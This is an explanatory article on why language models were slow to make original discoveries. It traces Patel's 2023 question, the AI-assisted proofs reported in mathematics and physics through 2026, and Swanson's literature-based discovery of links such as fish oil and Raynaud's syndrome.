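# Why language models with encyclopedic knowledge were slow to make original discoveries

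## The question Dwarkesh Patel asked in 2023

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after being trained on a large share of what people have written, including books, websites, computer code and much of the scientific literature. In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, whose company develops the Claude models, why such programs had "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a medical cure in the connection. He asked whether we shouldn't expect the same of the models.

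The premise that models had discovered nothing held until 2025, apart from some disputed cases. It is no longer true in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems on which OpenAI claimed results in a single release in October 2026, though mathematicians have yet to check many of the results. Patel accepted the point in *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. He named the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture (a claim about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart) as an example of what he had asked for. He also admitted to "totally moving the goalpost", since he now wants models to pose good problems and invent new concepts.

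Language models have discovered far less in most other sciences. This difference makes Patel's question more useful than it was in 2023, because people proposed answers before anyone knew which fields would see discoveries, and not all of those answers favored the same fields.

Patel was guessing about what a person who had memorized the scientific literature would notice, since nobody has ever memorized it, and he named no cure that anyone had found this way. His example also leaves out the work between noticing that two things cause the same symptom and having a treatment. Someone has to work out the mechanism the two causes share and find something that acts on it, which takes skill and usually a laboratory. A model could therefore contain both facts and still be far from a cure.

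### Amodei's reply

Amodei first said, "I'm not sure." In his experience, "discovery" and "creativity" were hard to define precisely in a trained system. He thought models did show ordinary creativity, since they could write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy and draw the kind of new connections that an ordinary person draws. But he agreed that they had made no "big" scientific discoveries. He thought this was mainly because they were not yet skilled enough. Another podcast host had just told him that models earned a B or a B minus, and he expected scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) to improve that.

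He then raised a harder question himself. Shouldn't models have an advantage even at modest skill, since they already know far more facts than any person? "I don't really have an answer to that," he said. He guessed that a discovery needs both the connections and a fairly high level of skill, in which case extra knowledge would help little until the models became more skilled.

He expected this knowledge to be especially useful in biology. He said that physics is a matter of thinking and coming up with a formula, whereas biology is so complicated that a researcher has to know a great many things. The models had that knowledge, and he thought they were "just on the cusp" of putting it together.

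This reply has been about half right. Models did become more skilled, and discoveries followed, but the fields came in a different order than it suggested. Mathematics advanced before biology, even though Amodei had identified mathematical proof as a weak spot earlier in the same conversation, saying that models were only beginning to manage relatively simple theorems and made "really dumb mistakes".

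Amodei made two other relevant remarks in Patel's interview, though not in answer to this question. Asked what he would blame if progress stalled, he pointed to the training objective, because the words that matter most for a hard task are rare and their signal could be lost among everything else. When he compared Claude with an employee, he said chatbots lack "a long life of prior experience". Both ideas have since become serious alternatives to the simple explanation that models needed more skill, and both depend on how developers build these systems.

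### How a language model is made and used

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred.

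Models learn a surprising amount from such a simple target. For example, Amodei said that a model needs arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals", and some grasp of other minds to continue a story in which Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing. But the formula weights every token equally, so a comma counts as much as any token in the decisive line of a proof.

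In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people who rate answers or from a verifier, a procedure that decides whether a result is correct. For a program, the verifier can be a set of tests. For a mathematical proof, it can be Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step. The model no longer has to match anything a person wrote, as long as its result passes the check.

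After RL of this second kind, on mathematics and code puzzles, models began on their own to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, according to a passage that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. The passage attributes most of the progress of 2025 to longer RL runs on models of roughly unchanged size. This matters for Amodei's forecast because "scaling" in 2023 mostly suggested larger models and more text, though he did say in the interview that longer tasks would depend on RL.

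A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes out before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can build on partial results it has already written. Without these written steps, it has to combine facts internally, within the fixed amount of computation that produces a single token.

Developers also surround models with scaffolds, software that prompts a model repeatedly, stores its outputs and gives it tools. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a model proposes programs, and the scaffold scores them automatically and builds new prompts from the better ones. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) distinguishes such systems from earlier successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because people can quickly adapt the newer systems to almost any problem with a measurable objective. According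 to the same post, announcements of discoveries by language models multiplied as RL on verifiable rewards spread. Because scaffolds improved and spending rose in the same period, the timing is only suggestive evidence that RL caused the increase.

After training, the developer normally freezes the weights, so a model that works out a useful trick in one conversation starts the next without it, unless a scaffold saves the trick and adds it to the new prompt. A deployed model also does no computing between prompts, whereas a chemist may have an idea about a difficult reaction while washing dishes, days after last working on it.

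### The question through 2025

Patel also asked his question on Twitter. According to Noah Carl's 2025 article in the magazine Aporia, the most popular reply came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT. Michaud speculated that a model trained only to predict the next token of human text may not learn the algorithms behind higher cognition, because learning them may not be the best way to lower its loss. Most people who replied accepted the premise that models had discovered nothing. Carl tried to contest it with a study in which judges picked the 40 best ideas for new products from a pool generated by MBA students and an AI system. The AI had produced 35 of them. But he soon decided that this didn't answer Patel, who had plainly meant connections that lead to scientific discoveries, not business ideas that may never work.

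*Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the question again. The blogger had quipped in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked them. He now found this "less clear" and passed on Patel's report that no good answers had come in. Patel was still asking the question in April.

Cole Wyeth, who writes on the forum LessWrong, made the strongest version of the claim in early 2025. He wrote that models had never done anything important, had proven no theorem that anyone cares about, and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He treated this as a crux, a test whose outcome would change his mind about where language models were heading.

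Abram Demski, another writer on the forum, thought zero was too low and asked readers for counterexamples. He had a secondhand example. A chemist who could not get a step of a synthesis to work had asked a model, which plausibly explained what was causing the failure and proposed a change to the setup. The change worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online, even knowing what to look for. Demski also doubted the figure because a system that predicts text well probably pieces together a picture of the world from scattered evidence, which can contain things that no single document states.

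The examples people gave in reply show why the argument was hard to settle. One respondent offered FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a model wrote millions of programs. A few of these built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, a result on a problem that mathematicians already cared about. It is unclear whether to credit the discovery to the model or to the search around it. Another respondent cited a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, for which models had suggested an interesting conjecture and a more elegant proof of it. But the mathematicians had already proven the conjecture, and they picked the elegant proof out of a lot of wrong output.

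When pressed in Demski's thread on what would count, Wyeth answered that a proof of any open conjecture in mathematics would, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. Models have since met that condition. Whether they have met his broader standard, "conceptual knowledge production", is still arguable, since a model can find a counterexample to somebody else's conjecture without contributing a new concept. The anecdotes of 2025 could not settle much either way. One good idea from a chatbot refutes "precisely zero", but Patel's question is why systems with so much knowledge produce good ideas at such a low rate.

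The question was still open in mid-2025. RAND's June commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) asked whether models were displaying intelligence or drawing on existing knowledge, and judged that they were not yet generating economic value outside computer programming.

### The explanations and what they predict

A discovery here means a true result that nobody knew before and that matters to people in the field. It can be a proof, a drug target or a faster algorithm, and people may have helped the model reach it.

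Making a discovery requires combining facts, generating ideas, judging which are worth pursuing, testing those, remembering the results, and getting someone to notice the finding. Failure at any one of these steps would have produced the same absence of discoveries in 2023, which is why so many explanations could coexist. The explanations have different implications for where the first discoveries would appear.

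| Proposed explanation | Where discoveries should come first |
|---|---|
| Models lacked skill, and scaling would supply it | Wherever broad knowledge counts for most; Amodei's candidate was biology |
| People rarely connect scattered facts either | Nowhere in particular, and mostly after a deliberate search |
| Models combine remembered facts poorly unless they write out the steps | In any field, once models write long chains of thought; unprompted connections stay rare |
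| Next-token training favours the usual continuation | Where RL has rewarded correct answers, above all mathematics and programming |
| Models produced too few candidates, or nobody could check them cheaply | Where a verifier exists: proofs, programs, numerical records |
| Models have poor research taste, the skill of choosing what is worth the effort | On problems that people have already posed; new questions and concepts come late, even in mathematics |
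| Ideas need experiments | In fields without laboratories; elsewhere at the speed of the experiments |
| Models do not learn from their own work or think between tasks | On problems that fit into one long session |
| Nobody asked, or nobody noticed | Wherever people start to pose problems in bulk, even to models already in use |

Several of these rows lead to mathematics, so we can't use success there to choose among them. Algorithms are a better test of whether easy checking is enough by itself, because a computer can time a program as easily as it can check a proof. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public records from August, found no clear acceleration across seven long-running optimization problems, while reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The optimization result suggests that easy checking is not enough. Biology tests whether knowledge and skill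 are enough without a laboratory. Within mathematics, the gap between solving problems and posing them is direct evidence about the role of taste.

The same survey lists reasons for an uneven record that have little to do with what models can discover, and these complicate all of the comparisons. People may have spent far more money on using models to find vulnerabilities than on using them for anything else. AI companies that find a faster training method have good reason to keep it secret. In some fields, the records are so poor that a real acceleration would hardly show in them.

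## What language models had discovered by late 2026

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for simple-sounding questions that went unsolved for decades, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks them. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". As the briefing *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open even though solutions were already published.

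Finding those papers was useful and drew on the kind of broad reading Patel had in mind. But a discovery has to be new, so the episode did not contradict his premise. It also gave mathematicians good reason to distrust the next announcement.

A fairer test came in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems. Leading experts wrote the problems and had already solved them, in at least a couple of cases after the question had been open for years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. Solving one would take much of the same work as a discovery, even though an expert had already solved it. The model has to build a whole argument in a specialized field, whereas a competition problem often requires only a short answer. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such a proof is correct without expert review. Each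 specialty has few experts, so a model that writes proofs faster than they can read them soon creates a backlog. OpenAI and Anthropic later dealt with this mainly by attaching Lean proofs to their results.

The same month, Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and David Skinner were studying a problem in theoretical physics, the scattering amplitudes of gluons, which are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate how likely an outcome of a collision is. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six particles, but the expressions were very complicated. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of particles. A version of GPT-5.2 inside a scaffold then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The formula also satisfied a standard recursion relation that physicists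 use to build up such amplitudes step by step. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that Strominger had not expected much, because ChatGPT's earlier answers had sounded clever but did not hold up. The model's contribution was real but narrow, because people had chosen the question and supplied the small cases from which it generalized.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture that proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Patel later named the counterexample as the kind of thing he had asked for.

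A square grid is a good way to get many pairs of points one unit apart. If neighboring points in a grid of *n* points are one unit apart, each inner point has four others at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs, since every pair involves two points. With a spacing of one fifth of a unit, each inner point has 12 others at distance one, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the count rises to about 6*n*. With a spacing of 1/65, it rises to about 18*n* if the grid is large enough, because 65² is a sum of two squares in more ways. Erdős obtained about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant, by choosing the spacing well as the grid grows.

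This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of *n*, but it grows only slightly faster than *n* because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model refuted this by proving that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*, there is an arrangement of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances.

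Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, explained in ScienceAlert that the proof uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. The grid construction already uses some number theory, in its sums of two squares, but eighty years of attempts to settle the conjecture had linked it to other areas, such as incidence geometry and graph theory. Will Sawin improved the result within days by the same line of reasoning. Even his version reportedly beats the grid only from around 10^2,000,000 points, so nobody could have found the result by having a computer try sets of points and count, which is closer to how FunSearch found its record.

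OpenAI published the paper alongside comments from leading mathematicians. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it, and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Daniel Litt said it was the first result from an AI working on its own that he found "interesting in itself". People contributed little beyond the initial prompt.

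The papers that followed are better evidence that the idea matters than the comments OpenAI printed beside its own result, because OpenAI chose those comments. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five of the papers. In one, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. (The conjecture was, roughly, that any *N* different numbers have close to *N*² different sums of pairs, close to *N*² different products of pairs, or both.) Bloom had been the sharpest critic of the October claim, seven months before OpenAI's model produced the result his paper builds on.

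Gowers credited language models with an "encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics" and wrote that many of the ideas in the proof were already in the literature. For those, an expert would have needed no hint, or only a generic suggestion to look something up. This is very close to Patel's picture of known facts that nobody had put together. Lee, however, thought the model succeeded because it could pursue huge numbers of speculative approaches, including ones unlikely to lead anywhere. The experts had less reason to be so patient, because most of them thought Erdős was right. The result therefore fits equally well with the view that models needed to combine what they knew and the view that they needed to produce more candidates.

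In the same week, a Google DeepMind team used one of its models to resolve nine lesser problems of Erdős's.

### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

At the start of August, OpenAI released ten more results, this time from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. They include the first construction of a non-sofic group, which answered a central question in group theory, and new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. The model generated the arguments and formalized each in Lean. People prepared the manuscripts with its help and took responsibility for their correctness.

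OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. That is cheap, but it covers only the successes. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving.

The ten papers also showed how little a Lean proof helps a reader understand a result. One paper concerns games in which two separated players share entangled particles. It proves that if the players cannot win a single game with certainty, their chance of winning every copy played at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen complained in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the paper explains routine setup at length, then introduces the crucial step deep inside as if it were obvious. The Lean proof did not help him understand it.

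In September the argument turned to whose ideas these were. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One asks whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. On September 8 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of this problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who worked on the problem in a personal capacity, posted their own papers on the breakdown of forced fluid equations the same day.

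Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Lee reports in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that the two mathematicians also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing power for the solution. OpenAI denied this too. If the allegation is right, people had the central idea and the model did the extensive work of carrying it out. It would be rash to count Navier–Stokes as evidence about where a model's ideas come from when there is only an accusation and a denial.

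The proof is probably sound, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match the argument in its paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

On October 6 OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for the number of problems it had put to the model, approximately 4,000. If each family corresponds to about one problem, OpenAI published something on roughly 9% of them. That is only a rough success rate, because the company left out results that it did not consider significant, and some of the manuscripts report only progress.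 The average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. If an attempt takes only a few hours of computing, one success in eleven is an excellent rate, though it would be a poor one for a mathematician who spends a year on each problem.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7, the day after their release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Infobae, OpenAI also corrected other manuscripts whose flaws invalidated their conclusions.

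About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and most of the doubt concerned the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most to be correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious ones. He wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed, which would be far more useful than further successes for working out what these systems can't do. Mathematicians disagreed about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, whereas Hector Pasten in Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors comparatively well.

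### The famous problems of October and November

OpenAI announced three larger results on October 26. One proves the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns the equation that describes how waves spread. As Inc. Russia explains, this implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had previously got as far as three. (A Kakeya set contains a line segment of a given length in every direction, and the conjecture concerns how small its dimension can be.)

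Another result is an algorithm that, if correct, refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the problem of setting many yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list holds. It implies that, in the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, and hundreds of papers relied on it. One of the five papers that followed the unit distance result assumes a stronger version, so the October result would also refute an assumption behind a theorem only months old. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the algorithm with Ryan Williams of MIT.

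The last of the three concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind physicists' account of every fundamental force except gravity. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and, separately, that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It withheld the model's 1,147-page proof and had a committee of five outside physicists assess the claim. They declared themselves satisfied on November 10. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the statement proved in about a million lines of Lean corresponds to the official problem, but its members do not claim to fully understand the written proof. The South African scientist George Ellis doubts that the claim is valid, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists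 Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*.

In the Yang–Mills proof, the model supplied an enormous amount of skilled labor for a plan that people already had. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s, because the programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacle. He knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof of it is far off.

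In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, have real part 1/2. This conjecture, the Riemann Hypothesis, matters because the positions of the zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, which relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and warned that his own description of its part of the argument "might make zero sense".

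A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Together, these checks are very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true.

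Mathematicians lack an explanation of the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At the beginning of December, no journal had published a human-readable version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, a Fields medalist, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understands it. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

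Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Efficient methods exist for computing determinants of any size. Valiant conjectured that none exist for permanents, so that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute one grows faster than any power of the table's width *n*.

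The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)), meaning at least *e* raised to a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds any power *n*^*k*, which equals *e*^(*k* log *n*), because (log *n*)^(4/3) outgrows log *n*. In August OpenAI had proved a bound of order *n*⁴/log *n* for formulas, a restricted way of computing the permanent. That bound grows more slowly than *n*⁴. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a warning from Anthropic's repository that "no human mathematician has checked the proof."

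On November 24 OpenAI claimed to have settled how fast computers can multiply matrices. The school method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that the exponent can be lower. One of the October manuscripts had already brought it down to 9/4, and the new paper argues that no method can do better. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes this impossibility proof as the bigger shock, because he had never expected it to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A companion paper claims matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. OpenAI formalized the main claims of both papers in Lean, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The theorems concern very large inputs, so they may not make any real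 computer faster.

Aaronson now presumes that a proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. This is reasonable when there is a Lean proof and someone has confirmed that it proves the claimed result. It is too generous for the October manuscripts without a Lean proof, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts.

Some of the best evidence from November came from outside the AI companies' announcements. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a non-random, linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that "the main ideas" were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra, and that they had verified and simplified the result. Researchers have less reason than an AI company to overstate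 a model's contribution, because doing so gives away credit for their own paper.

The table below covers mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics. People had already posed nearly all of these questions, often decades earlier, although some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed a few of the October ones itself.

| Date (2026) | Field and result | Who posed the question | Evidence that it is correct | What people added |
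|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Physics: formula for gluon amplitudes | The physicists involved | A proof and a standard recursion relation | The cases up to six particles |
| May | Geometry: counterexample on unit distances | Erdős, 1946 | Comments by leading mathematicians; later papers that build on it | Little beyond the prompt |
| August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Mathematicians and computer scientists | Lean proofs | Manuscripts, prepared with the model |
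| September | Fluid equations: forced Navier–Stokes | A case of a Millennium problem | A Lean proof that differs from the paper's | Disputed |
| October 6 | 372 families of results | Mostly earlier researchers | Lean for about 42% of main results; three manuscripts withdrawn | Choice of what to publish |
| October 26 | Analysis: local smoothing and Kakeya | Mathematicians | Text released for experts to study | Not reported |
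| October 26 | Computer science: Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | Impagliazzo, Paturi and others, 1999 | Lean proof; review by three specialists | Not reported |
| October 26 | Mathematical physics: Yang–Mills existence | Part of a Millennium problem | Lean proof; five physicists checked its statement | Balaban's techniques from the 1980s |
| November 20 | Number theory: Riemann Hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Lean proof and several independent checkers | Alpöge's approach and his substitute for Stepanov's technique |
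| November 23 | Computer science: VP ≠ VNP | Valiant, 1979 | Lean proofs | Not reported |
| November 23 | Algorithms: minimum spanning trees | Computer scientists, decades ago | Verification by the three authors | Verification and simplification |
| November 24 | Algorithms: matrix multiplication and Fourier transform | Computer scientists, since the 1960s | Lean proofs of the main claims | Not reported |

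## How often people connect scattered facts

People may be no better than models at noticing connections among the things they know. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised this objection in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* in April 2025. Patel had asked his question of Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress.

Alexander's evidence was that English speakers use "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" for decades without noticing that all four come from an old root meaning something like luck or occurrence. The connection seems obvious once they read about it in an etymological dictionary. Alexander concluded that checking a connection is much easier than finding it. Even checking takes some care because, as he said, plenty of words look related and aren't.

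This example shows that someone can know every part of a connection and still not notice it, which is a problem for Patel's assumption. But people can find such connections, since somebody had to work out the etymology before it went into the dictionary. Most speakers also have no reason to wonder where "perhaps" comes from, while many people have a reason to look for cures.

Patel replied with the example of David Anthony, who wrote *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*. As Patel told it, Anthony saw that languages across India and Europe share inherited words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse". People have had these technologies for only about 6,000 years, so the languages must descend from one that people still spoke after the technologies appeared. About a decade later, genetic evidence pointed to a particular people, the Yamnaya.

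Anthony's case shows that a person can connect facts from distant fields and be right. But we can't know from one success how many linguists and archaeologists knew the same facts and missed the connection. Anthony also had a good reason to look at those words, because they name inventions, which have a date, unlike most things people have words for. Alexander similarly thought that Anthony succeeded more through years of work, "good heuristics" and some luck than by having all the information in memory.

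Alexander then sketched how a model might do it. A scaffold could have the model compare every combination of words it knows, write down the pairs that sound alike, and think harder about any cluster that appears. He didn't think anyone had tried this, and he expected it to fail at first because there are too many combinations. People discard most of the hopeless ones before they become conscious of them, and the models would need heuristics as good as that. (Kokotajlo added that nobody had trained the models to make such connections.)

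Patel mentioned a better test case when he restated his question. He said "some guy" had noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine, and that magnesium supplements had then cured a lot of migraines. He was referring to Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, whose work is the best-documented example of a person making the kind of connection Patel had in mind.

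### Don Swanson's searches

Swanson was interested in what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Two groups of researchers each publish half of an idea, and nobody puts the halves together because the groups don't read each other's papers.

Swanson's first example, in 1986, was fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood stops flowing to the fingers in the cold. Some papers reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually viscous blood. Papers in a separate literature reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. No paper had connected the two findings until he proposed that fish oil might help.

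Researchers now call this the A–B–C method. A is a substance (fish oil), C is a disease (Raynaud's), and B is something that both literatures discuss (blood viscosity). If papers link A to B and other papers link B to C, but none link A to C, then A might affect C. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes how a searcher looks up titles about A and titles about C in the medical database MEDLINE, then lists the terms they share. A computer can produce that list, but someone still has to decide which terms could be part of a biological mechanism, and Swanson thought this generally required human expertise.

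The clinical evidence for fish oil is encouraging but thin. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, write that clinical research confirmed Swanson's hypothesis, which seems a bit strong for a trial of this size. In their abstract, the trial's researchers also cite the effect of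 these fatty acids on blood vessels as the reason for testing fish oil, so they may have reached the idea without Swanson.

The magnesium story is more complicated than Patel's version. In 1988 Swanson described eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency, which he had found by studying the two literatures separately. But he was not the first to suggest the treatment. Swanson (2011) recounts in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* that Vosgerau, a German doctor, reported in 1973 that magnesium injections quickly ended attacks in ten migraine patients. An author named Simon had claimed the same in 1967, in six sentences of a book about magnesium. Other researchers cited Vosgerau's article only twice in the next 15 years.

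Swanson discussed these reports openly in 1988, along with two more from 1985. In the following decade, 57 articles cited Vosgerau's paper or one of the two later ones, and 55 of them also cited Swanson. So he supplied possible mechanisms and drew attention to the treatment, which was valuable, but the treatment was already in print. This is fairly close to what GPT-5 did when it found existing solutions to ten Erdős problems. If Swanson's work on migraine counts as the kind of connection models ought to make, GPT-5's literature search deserves some credit too. The main difference is that Swanson was honest about what he had found, whereas OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced GPT-5's finds as new solutions.

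It is also unclear whether magnesium cures many migraines. *Non-Pharmacological Approaches for Migraine* counts five randomized trials of oral magnesium for preventing attacks. In the first, with 20 women, magnesium reduced pain scores but did not reduce the frequency of attacks more than a placebo did. In the second, 43 patients took magnesium for two months and a placebo for two months. Attacks became significantly less frequent only in the patients who took the placebo first, possibly because magnesium was still working in the others after they switched to the placebo.

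It is hard to say how many such connections an ordinary scientist makes in a career. Swanson is probably near the upper end for someone working from published papers alone, since he invented the method and used it for years. Bekhuis lists four links from Swanson's papers: the two above, one between arginine and the hormone somatomedin C, and one about viruses as weapons.

### Automated searches of the literature

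Software can easily reproduce Swanson's fish-oil link if someone tells it which two topics to compare. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) describes a rerun that used only article titles. The Raynaud's titles contained 4,554 different terms and the fish-oil titles 1,059. Only 27 terms appeared in both sets, few enough for a person to read in minutes, and one of them was blood viscosity.

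Researchers call this closed discovery, because the searcher starts with both the substance and the disease. In open discovery the searcher starts with only the disease, which is much harder. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, ranked everything that shared intermediate terms with Raynaud's by the number of terms shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and in a similar ranking for migraine, magnesium came 166th. A more refined statistical measure ranked both even lower. Wren also noted that Swanson had not used open discovery in these cases. He must have had some other reason to consider fish oil, which supports Alexander's view that making such connections depends in large part on good heuristics.

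Other researchers have also tested their software on Swanson's examples. A good score proves little, because every developer in the field already knows the right answers and can easily keep adjusting a method until it produces them. According to *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026), several reviews have criticized the field for weak evaluation.

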